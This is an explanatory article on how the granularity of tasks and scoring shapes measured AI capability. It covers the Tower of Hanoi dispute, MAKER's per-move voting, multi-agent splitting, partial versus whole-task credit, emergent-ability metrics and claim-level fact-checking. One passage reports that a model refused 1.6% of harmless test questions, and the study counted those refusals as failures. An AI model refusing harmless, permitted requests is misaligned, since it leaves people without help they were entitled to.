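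A shrinking share of reasoning doesn't explain Zhao's result on the arithmetic chains, where Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per requested step when the task doubled (195 instead of 144). Zhao also tried a version in which each calculation was independent and written out in full. In that version, tokens per step fell slightly, as Li and colleagues would predict, and accuracy on the first 24 steps fell by only 3.6 points. There are probably at least two ways in which extra work harms a model's performance on a part it could do alone, and an experimenter who measures only accuracy can't tell which one is responsible.

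### When a model can see its own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models over many turns of a conversation. They wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they can't carry out a plan, so they supplied the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. Each step consists of one look-up and one addition.

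All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in the main comparison, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Carried-over mistakes don't explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

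Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls during a long conversation because of its length or because of the model's own earlier errors. They rewrote the conversation so that the model's earlier answers were either all correct or wrong at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, small models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell for the large models too, and it fell further the more errors there were. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the way it has been going, which makes another wrong sum likely after many wrong ones.

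Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right instead of producing the most likely continuation. Another is that their reasoning about each turn did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason, whereas asking them to check their own work solved only part of the problem.

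Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Sinha and colleagues point out that a sum can in theory be computed in parallel, so these figures may not carry over to tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

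Giving a model small pieces is therefore not enough if all the earlier pieces stay in its context. Feeding it one step per turn in a single long conversation makes the pieces as small as possible but leaves its past errors in the context. Separate calls that receive only the current total would remove the record of those errors, although a wrong total would still be passed on unless someone caught it.

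### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about how much to ask of a model at once concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If each move counts as one step, the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 steps, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

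In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out the complete list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) but almost never right with eight or more (at least 255 moves). The accuracy of every reasoning model they tested collapsed beyond some puzzle size. Near that size the models also began to reason less, though they were mostly well below their length limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and were poor at following a procedure exactly.

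*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that Apple's test had confused solving the puzzle with typing out the solution. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the paper calls this test preliminary. The paper also argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is always easy to determine. River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, has more options at each point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a version that takes only 11 moves.

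The program test is good evidence that the models knew the method, but it doesn't address the rest of Apple's conclusion, because a computer runs the program and makes all 32,767 moves. Apple's own finding that supplying the method didn't help is consistent with the models already knowing it. Sinha and colleagues likewise attribute the failures to carrying out the plan.

Length limits explain only some of the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which is about 250 per move with eight disks but fewer than two with 15. No model could have written out every move for 15 disks, but the failures began with far fewer disks.

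A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the collapse either. At a constant rate, a model that succeeds 95% of the time on 31 moves would succeed about 66% of the time on 255, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse. It also made its first mistake at around move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for 10, so if the model was following the shortest route, it failed earlier in the same sequence of moves when more had to follow. This looks like a second case of what Zhao found, though it comes from 25 attempts per puzzle size and the test wasn't designed to measure this effect.

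### One move per call

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another reply to Apple, notes that the failures were especially marked when models had to give the full solution in one pass. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues tested the opposite extreme with MAKER, a system that makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right.

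Small pieces alone would not have achieved this. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used, gpt-4.1-mini, made a mistake on something like one move in a thousand, so it would have failed early in the puzzle. The gain came from voting on each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is then

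*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, *p*⁴ is 0.9606 and (1 − *p*)⁴ is 0.00000001. The vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. Over a million moves, the chance of no mistake at all is about 99%. The lead required makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
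| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

This reliability is cheap. At *p* = 0.99 a lead of four takes an average of only 4.1 votes, because the votes nearly always agree. Each additional vote makes a mistake 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. (A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model was more accurate.)

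Voting becomes expensive when the pieces are larger. If each call has to return *m* moves, two answers count as the same vote only if all *m* moves match. With *p* = 0.99 and *m* = 100, just 37% of answers are right throughout, and the others contain mistakes in many different places, so most votes are wasted. For a task of *s* steps, with a cost of *c* for generating one step, the expected cost is approximately

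*c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1) × (2*p* − 1))

Because *p*^(*m*−1) is in the denominator, the cost grows exponentially with the size of the pieces. At *p* = 0.99 and a fixed *k*, ten-move pieces cost 9% more than single moves, 100-move pieces cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-move pieces cost about 23,000 times as much.

These figures depend on two simplifications that have opposite effects. The formula uses the same *p* for a move whether the call contains one move or a thousand. If moves are harder in longer calls, as in Zhao's experiments, large pieces are even worse than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the cost per move is the same for calls of any size, but in practice every call has to repeat the rules and the strategy, which makes very small pieces less attractive. If reading the background takes most of a job's tokens, the cheapest piece could be much larger than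 one step.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. If a particular move had *p* below 0.5, a larger *k* would only make the wrong answer more certain. Meyerson and colleagues did find moves on which two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would produce. They reduced these by throwing away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, on the grounds that a model that rambles about a simple move is probably confused. (Software that repaired the formatting instead of discarding the answer made the shared errors more common.)

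The main objection to MAKER as a measure of capability is that people supplied the steps in advance. They chose the strategy, made each move one step, and decided what information each call should pass to the next. They also knew the correct answer to every step beforehand, so they could measure *p* on a random sample and choose the model and *k* accordingly. Nobody has these answers for a new software project. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good decomposition automatically is an open problem, and that some important tasks may not have one. They report promising early results with a version that splits multiplication problems itself, using votes to decide how, but multiplication is still very different from work in which the steps are unclear.

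### Splitting a job between several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested splitting tasks that nobody had divided in advance. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, task instructions and maximum number of rounds of work, and the members of a team had to share those rounds.

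The results on two of the benchmarks, PlanCraft and Finance Agent, were almost opposite. PlanCraft has crafting tasks in Minecraft, where each action depends on the last. Finance Agent has research tasks for a junior financial analyst.

| Arrangement | PlanCraft | Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 34.9% |
| A coordinator divides the work and combines the results | 28.2% | 63.1% |
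| Agents discuss the task as equals | 33.2% | 60.9% |
| A coordinator, with some discussion between agents | 34.6% | 60.4% |
| Agents work separately and a program joins their answers | 17.0% | about 55% |

Performance was 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's on PlanCraft and up to 81% higher on Finance Agent.

The run records suggest why. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. With a coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory, which all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, and the messages about them used up rounds that the team needed for the task. On Finance Agent, one agent could read the news and regulations while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent covered the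 same sources one after another, and less thoroughly.

Kim and colleagues also attribute the losses to missing context. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, but a team has to compress what its agents have seen into messages, which loses details. This is plausible, but each agent on a team also had fewer rounds, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A team with the same messages and a larger budget might have done better.

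They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this is weak. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the single agent was well above the threshold at 62.9%, but agents that discussed the task as equals did slightly better, at 66.4%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, the single agent was below the threshold at 31.8%, but agents working separately did about a third worse. The statistical model behind the rule explains roughly 40% of the variation in combinations it was not fitted to. On the two software benchmarks, each combination was tried on only 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five points.

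### When smaller pieces help

The Tower of Hanoi is at least as sequential as PlanCraft, yet splitting it worked, so a fixed order of steps can't fully explain why splitting didn't work on PlanCraft. The difference is partly in where the tasks were split. Meyerson and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi between moves, where the next call needs only the position of the disks, and they took several votes on each piece. The coordinator in PlanCraft split the task by role, into research, inventory and crafting, and had to work within a fixed budget. Finance Agent could be split by role because an agent can read a company's accounts without having read the news.

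Smaller pieces therefore raise measured capability when a short message can carry everything the next piece needs and the piece is either easier alone or can be checked by someone. They lower measured capability when the message leaves out something that matters. In the login repair, for example, the first call might report that the page accepts empty passwords but leave out that it also accepts requests with no password field. A second call given only this report could then write a repair that fits the report perfectly but doesn't handle those requests.

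Even a small chance of losing something essential at each handover can cancel the benefit of splitting a task. Suppose that using separate calls raised the success rate for the whole job from 60% to 90% in the earlier ten-step example. If each of the nine handovers had a 4.5% chance of losing something essential, the success rate would fall back to 60%.

When a job is split into pieces, the score also reflects how well it was split. A model's failure to list 255 moves in one go does not show what someone could accomplish with the same model by dividing the work carefully, which matters more if the concern is misuse. An evaluator could measure how much splitting helped or hurt by running the job both ways with the same total budget and keeping the messages passed between the pieces.

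## Scoring the parts and the whole of the same run

Scoring the same runs at a different granularity can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose every task in a test has five equal steps. Agent A completes only the first four steps of every task. Agent B completes half of the tasks and no steps of the rest. With partial credit, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. If only finished tasks count, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

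Some benchmarks use a rule between these two. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of workplace tasks, gives half of the credit for points earned at checkpoints and the other half only for passing every checkpoint:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 98% of the points on a task therefore scores 49%, and the last 2% of the points would add another 51. *AgencyBench* (2026) grades each task from 0 to 10 and counts it as passed if the agent gets at least 60% of the marks. Applied to agents A and B, the four rules give:

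| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps completed | 80% | 50% |
| Finished tasks only | 0% | 50% |
| Half for steps, half for finishing (*TheAgentCompany*) | 40% | 50% |
| Pass at 60% of the marks (*AgencyBench*) | 100% | 50% |

If an evaluator reserves a share *w* of each task's credit for finishing it, A scores 0.8 × (1 − *w*), while B scores 50% whatever *w* is. B scores higher than A once *w* is above 37.5%. The right value of *w* depends on what happens to unfinished work. If a person completes whatever the agent leaves, at an hour per step, A leaves one hour of work per task and B leaves two and a half on average. If nobody will finish the tasks, A has produced nothing of use.

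### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The best-known dispute of this kind was about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This mattered for safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

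*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produced most of the jumps. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*⁵, the same multiplication as in the ten-step login repair, with digits in place of steps. When *p* rises from 50% to 70%, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 17%. When *p* rises from 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits again falls by one, but accuracy on whole answers jumps from 17% to 59%.

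They tested this on models of different sizes from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

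Part of the abruptness also came from having too few test questions. A model that is right once in 500 attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't rerun most of the other models for which people had claimed emergent abilities, so they looked at how those claims had been scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required the output to match the target exactly. The other scored a multiple-choice answer 1 if the model gave the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

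Some of the replies criticised the gradual metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out jumps on multiple-choice questions. The score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option gets an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. So a smooth curve on a gradual metric can partly reflect better-hedged guesses.

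Other replies reported jumps that remained under gradual metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among tasks where performance still changes abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

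Another reply, which needs no new experiment, is that the user may need the whole answer. An invoice total with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so whoever depends on it will experience a sudden change even if accuracy on single digits changes smoothly.

In practice, the smooth curve matters if it helps predict the jump. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's first reason for calling emergent abilities notable is that they are hard to predict from smaller models. For sums, the digit formula gives a prediction, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it falsely assumes errors are independent. For a cyberattack or a research project, someone would first have to find a measure that improves smoothly, then work out which value corresponds to success.

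### How benchmarks divide their tasks

Agent benchmarks usually define the parts of a task in advance, but some use those parts to divide the agent's work as well as its score. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which contestants have to find a secret string called a flag. Most were too hard for the agents of the time, so the researchers wrote a series of questions for each task, ending with one that asks for the flag. They ran every agent once without the questions and once with them. A run with the questions gives two scores: the share of questions answered correctly and whether the agent found the flag.

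Different models lead on these two scores. On the guided runs, OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions (46.8%) but found only 10% of the flags. GPT-4o answered 28.7% of the questions and found the most flags (17.5%). Without the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 17.5% of the flags. Each flag counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gaps in flags found are only two or three tasks.

The questions also help the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the second question asks which file contains a weakness, and the third includes that file's name. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and everything after it right. Guided agents also had five rounds per question, or 25 for a task with five questions, while unguided agents had 15 for the whole task. With guidance, Llama 3.1 405B went from three flags to six, but three of the eight models each found one flag fewer. *Beyond Success Rate*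 (2026) uses 39 of the Cybench tasks without the questions and scores only the flags.

*SciCode* (2024) divides 80 research programming problems into 338 subproblems. A model gets the subproblems in order, and a main problem counts as solved only if the code for every subproblem passes its tests. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code for each subproblem may also call the reference solutions to the earlier ones. So even the main-problem score, though strict, measures how well a model works on problems that someone else has divided.

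*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research papers, uses a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the whole replication, the next level might be the paper's main contributions, and the branches end in specific results that a grader can check. Its 20 papers have 8,316 of these end points, more than 400 per paper. Each part has a weight relative to its neighbours. If a contribution carries half of the weight at the top level and one result carries a tenth of the weight within it, that result decides 5% of the grade. An author of each paper helped to write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. (How well language models apply rubrics as judges belongs to the next section.)

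The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts steps in simulated attacks on computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI gives the model the whole task at once, so counting steps affects only the score.

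### Parts and wholes in 2026

| Test | Model | Parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, original | Kimi K3 | 60.3% of subproblems | 21.9% of problems |
| SciCode, original | Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| SciCode, corrected | Kimi K3 | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| SciCode, corrected | Seed 2.1 Pro | 89.9% | 79.7% |
| SciCode, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps | 0 of 10 runs |
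| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 steps | 3 of 10 runs |

Of the 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested on the original SciCode problems, Kimi K3 solved the most subproblems and Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most main problems. Much of this disagreement, which resembles the example of agents A and B, came from faulty tests. Hu and colleagues checked every problem and found 192 defects that could cause a correct solution to fail, such as a test that accepted only one sign convention when the question allowed two. The defects affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the main problems, because one faulty test is enough to fail a whole problem. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol came first on both levels, and Seed 2.1 Pro was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on both. Chance may also have contributed to the original disagreement, because most scores come from a single run and Seed led Kimi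 by only three main problems.

Some disagreement between the subproblem and whole-problem scores remained after the corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed almost the same number of subproblems, 22 and 23 out of 287, but Claude's failures were spread over 14 main problems and DeepSeek's over ten. DeepSeek therefore scored 84.4% on whole problems and Claude 78.1%. For a given number of failed subproblems, a model's whole-task score is higher when the failures fall in fewer tasks.

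Help with the parts also affects the score on the whole more than the score on the parts. Each SciCode subproblem can come with background notes written by an expert. Without the notes, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 97.2% to 80.5% on the corrected subproblems and from 87.5% to 51.6% on main problems.

Mythos Preview's average number of steps on The Last Ones describes few of its runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took across ten attempts. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the improvement over Opus 4.6's average therefore came from the three complete runs.

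Ten runs are also very few for a whole-task score. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, but on these numbers alone the difference between three and six could easily be luck. Counting steps gives more data per run, but not 32 times as much, since an agent stuck at step 18 fails all the later steps for the same reason.

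### Novices with and without AI

The same problem arises when researchers test people who use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 of them had only ordinary internet access, while 77 also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the core of a multi-stage laboratory workflow.

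Four people in the AI group completed the whole workflow (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI access having cut the chance of completion to about a quarter or having raised it more than two and a half times. With only nine completions among 153 people, a whole-workflow score could reliably detect only a very large effect.

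Hong and colleagues also divided the work into procedural steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. If the steps were independent, chance would almost never produce such a one-sided result. But the same people appear at every step, and someone who completes the first is more likely to complete the second, so a small early lead can carry through the whole sequence. A statistical model that treated each person's progress as a single result found moderate evidence of a benefit, with a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users got further.

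"No significant difference" and "ahead on 21 of 22 steps" both accurately describe the same trial, and a reader who sees only one of them will probably be misled. The step results matter for assessing misuse because a person with more time or outside help might finish what these participants didn't. But the step results don't establish how often that would happen, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old.

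### Right once and right every time

An evaluator can also treat repeated attempts as the parts and require all of them to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and ran every question six times.

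The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries in a family, four at each of its four questions. Kelly and colleagues calculated this from the six runs. They scored each question by the share of the 15 possible sets of four runs in which the model was right every time. A question the model got right in five of the six runs scored a third, because only five of the 15 sets leave out the wrong answer. They multiplied the scores of the four questions to get the family's score.

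| What has to be right | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 tries in a family | 100% | 99.3% |
| One try at one question | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Four of four tries at one question | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| All 16 tries in a family | 92.4% | 63.0% |
| All 16 tries, if every error were independent | 70% | 23% |

The gap between the two models grows from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on all 16. The estimates in the last row, which raise each model's single-try score to the 16th power, are far too low because the errors cluster. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. METR found the same pattern among programming tasks.

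The evaluator chooses how many successes to require, here 16, and any system that ever makes mistakes will score near zero if that number is high enough. People would do badly too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question, and all four were right on only 63% of the questions in the final set. (Four different people are not the same as four runs of one model, but the rule is equally strict.) The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The 86% is useful for comparing models on these questions, but it would be a poor estimate of how often a model fails at easy work in general.

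Strict scoring also magnifies failures that have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score on families from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure usefulness.

### Steps that the agent never reaches

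Partial credit is harder to assign when steps depend on each other. Suppose a task has five steps in sequence and an agent fails the second. If the evaluator counts the remaining steps as failed, the agent scores 20%. If the evaluator counts only the two attempted steps, the agent scores 50%. If the evaluator supplies the correct result of the second step and the agent then completes the last three, the agent scores 80%.

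*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, counts a check as failed if a check it depends on has failed. SciCode instead supplies the reference solutions to earlier steps. Counting later steps as failed measures how far the agent gets by itself, while supplying the missing result measures which skills it has. A designer who supplies results will notice an agent that is poor at starting but good at everything else. However, an evaluator should not add up the resulting scores to estimate what the agent would do unaided.

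Leaving out unattempted steps favours agents that get stuck early on hard tasks, because their later steps are then scored mostly on easy tasks. These agents seem to become more reliable toward the end, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks produced a falling hazard rate.

AISI ran into the problem of unreached steps with Cooling Tower, a range built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure to complete the range was not evidence that it lacked the industrial skills. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

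### Choosing a level for a decision

Scores on parts are most informative when models almost never complete the whole task. No model before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, so only the step counts showed that models were getting closer. Near the top of the scale, whole-task scores separate models better. On the corrected SciCode problems, the 12 models range from 84% to 98% on subproblems but from 69% to 92% on main problems.

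An evaluator also needs to know what the parts are before counting them. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route into the network, so there is no intended path to count steps along. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An evaluator following only the whole-task score would have seen it go from zero to complete success between one model and the next.

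One objection to partial credit is that the weights are arbitrary. Equal weights have the same problem, because a trivial step counts as much as the one the job depends on, and splitting the trivial step in two would double its weight. The weights in *PaperBench* at least come from people who know the papers, but they reflect the importance of a result rather than its difficulty, so an agent could earn a good grade from important results that were easy to reproduce. An evaluator can check how much the weights matter by trying others. If one agent leads under every plausible set of weights, the choice hardly matters. If the leader changes, as it does for A and B at 37.5%, the evaluator should report the parts separately.

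Whole-task scores need no weights because they count a run as a failure if any required part fails. This suits the login repair better than the half-corrected diagram. Someone also has to decide what the whole task includes, because a software change can pass all its automated tests and still fail a maintainer's review.

For a company that wants to hand work to an agent, the most useful figure may be the human time left over, rather than either score. In the opening example, A leaves an hour of work on every task and B leaves five hours on half of them. If it takes more than a few minutes to find out which of B's tasks failed, that time should be added to B's total. But if none of the company's employees can do the fifth step, which A leaves undone, A's 80% is no use to them.

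## Judging an answer claim by claim or as a whole

A person or a model has to read a biography or a research summary to judge it, because a program cannot test such texts the way it can test whether an agent found a flag or repaired a login page. The reader can give one verdict on the whole text or divide it into claims and judge each one separately.

The usual way to divide the judgement of a long text is *decompose-then-verify*. One model, the *decomposer*, cuts the text into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to check as single facts. Another model, the *verifier*, compares each claim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

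*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced this score because sentences often mix true and false information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences had both supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators split biographies of 183 people into individual facts and checked each one. The source supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates were within 2% of the human scores.

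The score gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong profession. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography of Marie Curie that says only that she was a scientist would score 100%. ChatGPT declined to write about 14% of the people, and those refusals don't lower its score.

### One sentence, two claims or five

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. The only mistake is the last date, which should be 1911.

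| Cut into | Supported | Not supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims | Born in Warsaw in 1867 | Won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 | 50% |
| Five claims | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won a Nobel Prize; won it in chemistry | Won it in 1921 | 80% |

The finer split raises the score because it separates the wrong year from the correct information about the prize. Splitting more finely can also lower the score. If the sentence said that Curie was born in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1921 for a novel, it would score 50% when split into two claims but 40% when split into five, since only her birthplace and the fact that she won a Nobel Prize are right.

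*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of splitting the same texts into claims, using biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. The methods produced between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography and average scores between 24.1% and 35.3%. The number of claims doesn't explain the differences in score, because the methods that produced the most and the fewest claims both averaged 33.0%. The lowest score came from PredPatt, a program that splits sentences according to their grammar. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim that "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. The decomposer's mistakes therefore counted against the models that wrote the biographies.

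The choice of decomposer also changed some rankings. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT under six of the seven methods but about one point lower under PredPatt. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model beat the 13-billion version under five of the seven. But when Wanner and colleagues discarded claims that didn't follow from the original sentence, the larger Vicuna led under all seven, by 2 to 4 points. One possible reason for the change is that the data included refusals, such as an apology for having no information about a person, and the decomposers still had to extract claims from them.

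### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove information that the verifier needs. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. If the sentence is split at "and", the second claim is that "he" received the prize, and a verifier that sees only this claim can't tell who "he" is. Checking that every name in the sentence appears in at least one claim would not catch the problem, because the first claim still contains Einstein's name.

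Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, measured how often lost context changes the verdict on a claim. A model wrote each claim twice, once without context and once with it restored, so that "She has appeared in several television series" became a claim about Susan Sarandon. Restoring the context changed the verdict for 19% of claims, mostly from false to true, and raised the average score from 35.9% to 47.7%. In about half of the changes from false to true, the rewriting had replaced a pronoun.

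Restored context can also be wrong. The verifier rejected a true claim that Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career, because the rewritten claim gave him another wrestler's name. If a model restores context before splitting the answer into claims, the same fact can also be counted more than once. The claim that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker may appear once for every sentence about him, and each copy raises the score.

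To avoid both problems, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze gave the verifier both versions and asked it to check only the bare claim. This raised the average to 51.6%. Across all their arrangements, the same biographies scored from 33.0% to 61.5%. In some of their examples, the added context corrected a verdict, but they didn't compare the scores with human verdicts, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

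### Fitting the claims to the verifier

The best size for a claim also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) joined single facts into claims of two, four, eight or 16 facts. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". When the verifiers could look up evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs, and a small T5 model trained for fact-checking about groups of four.

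Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88), so Lu and colleagues used it as a reward to train a model that decides whether to keep splitting a claim. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points on PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts. On ChatGPT claims, confidence rose but accuracy mostly didn't. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the verifier being too weak for harder claims.

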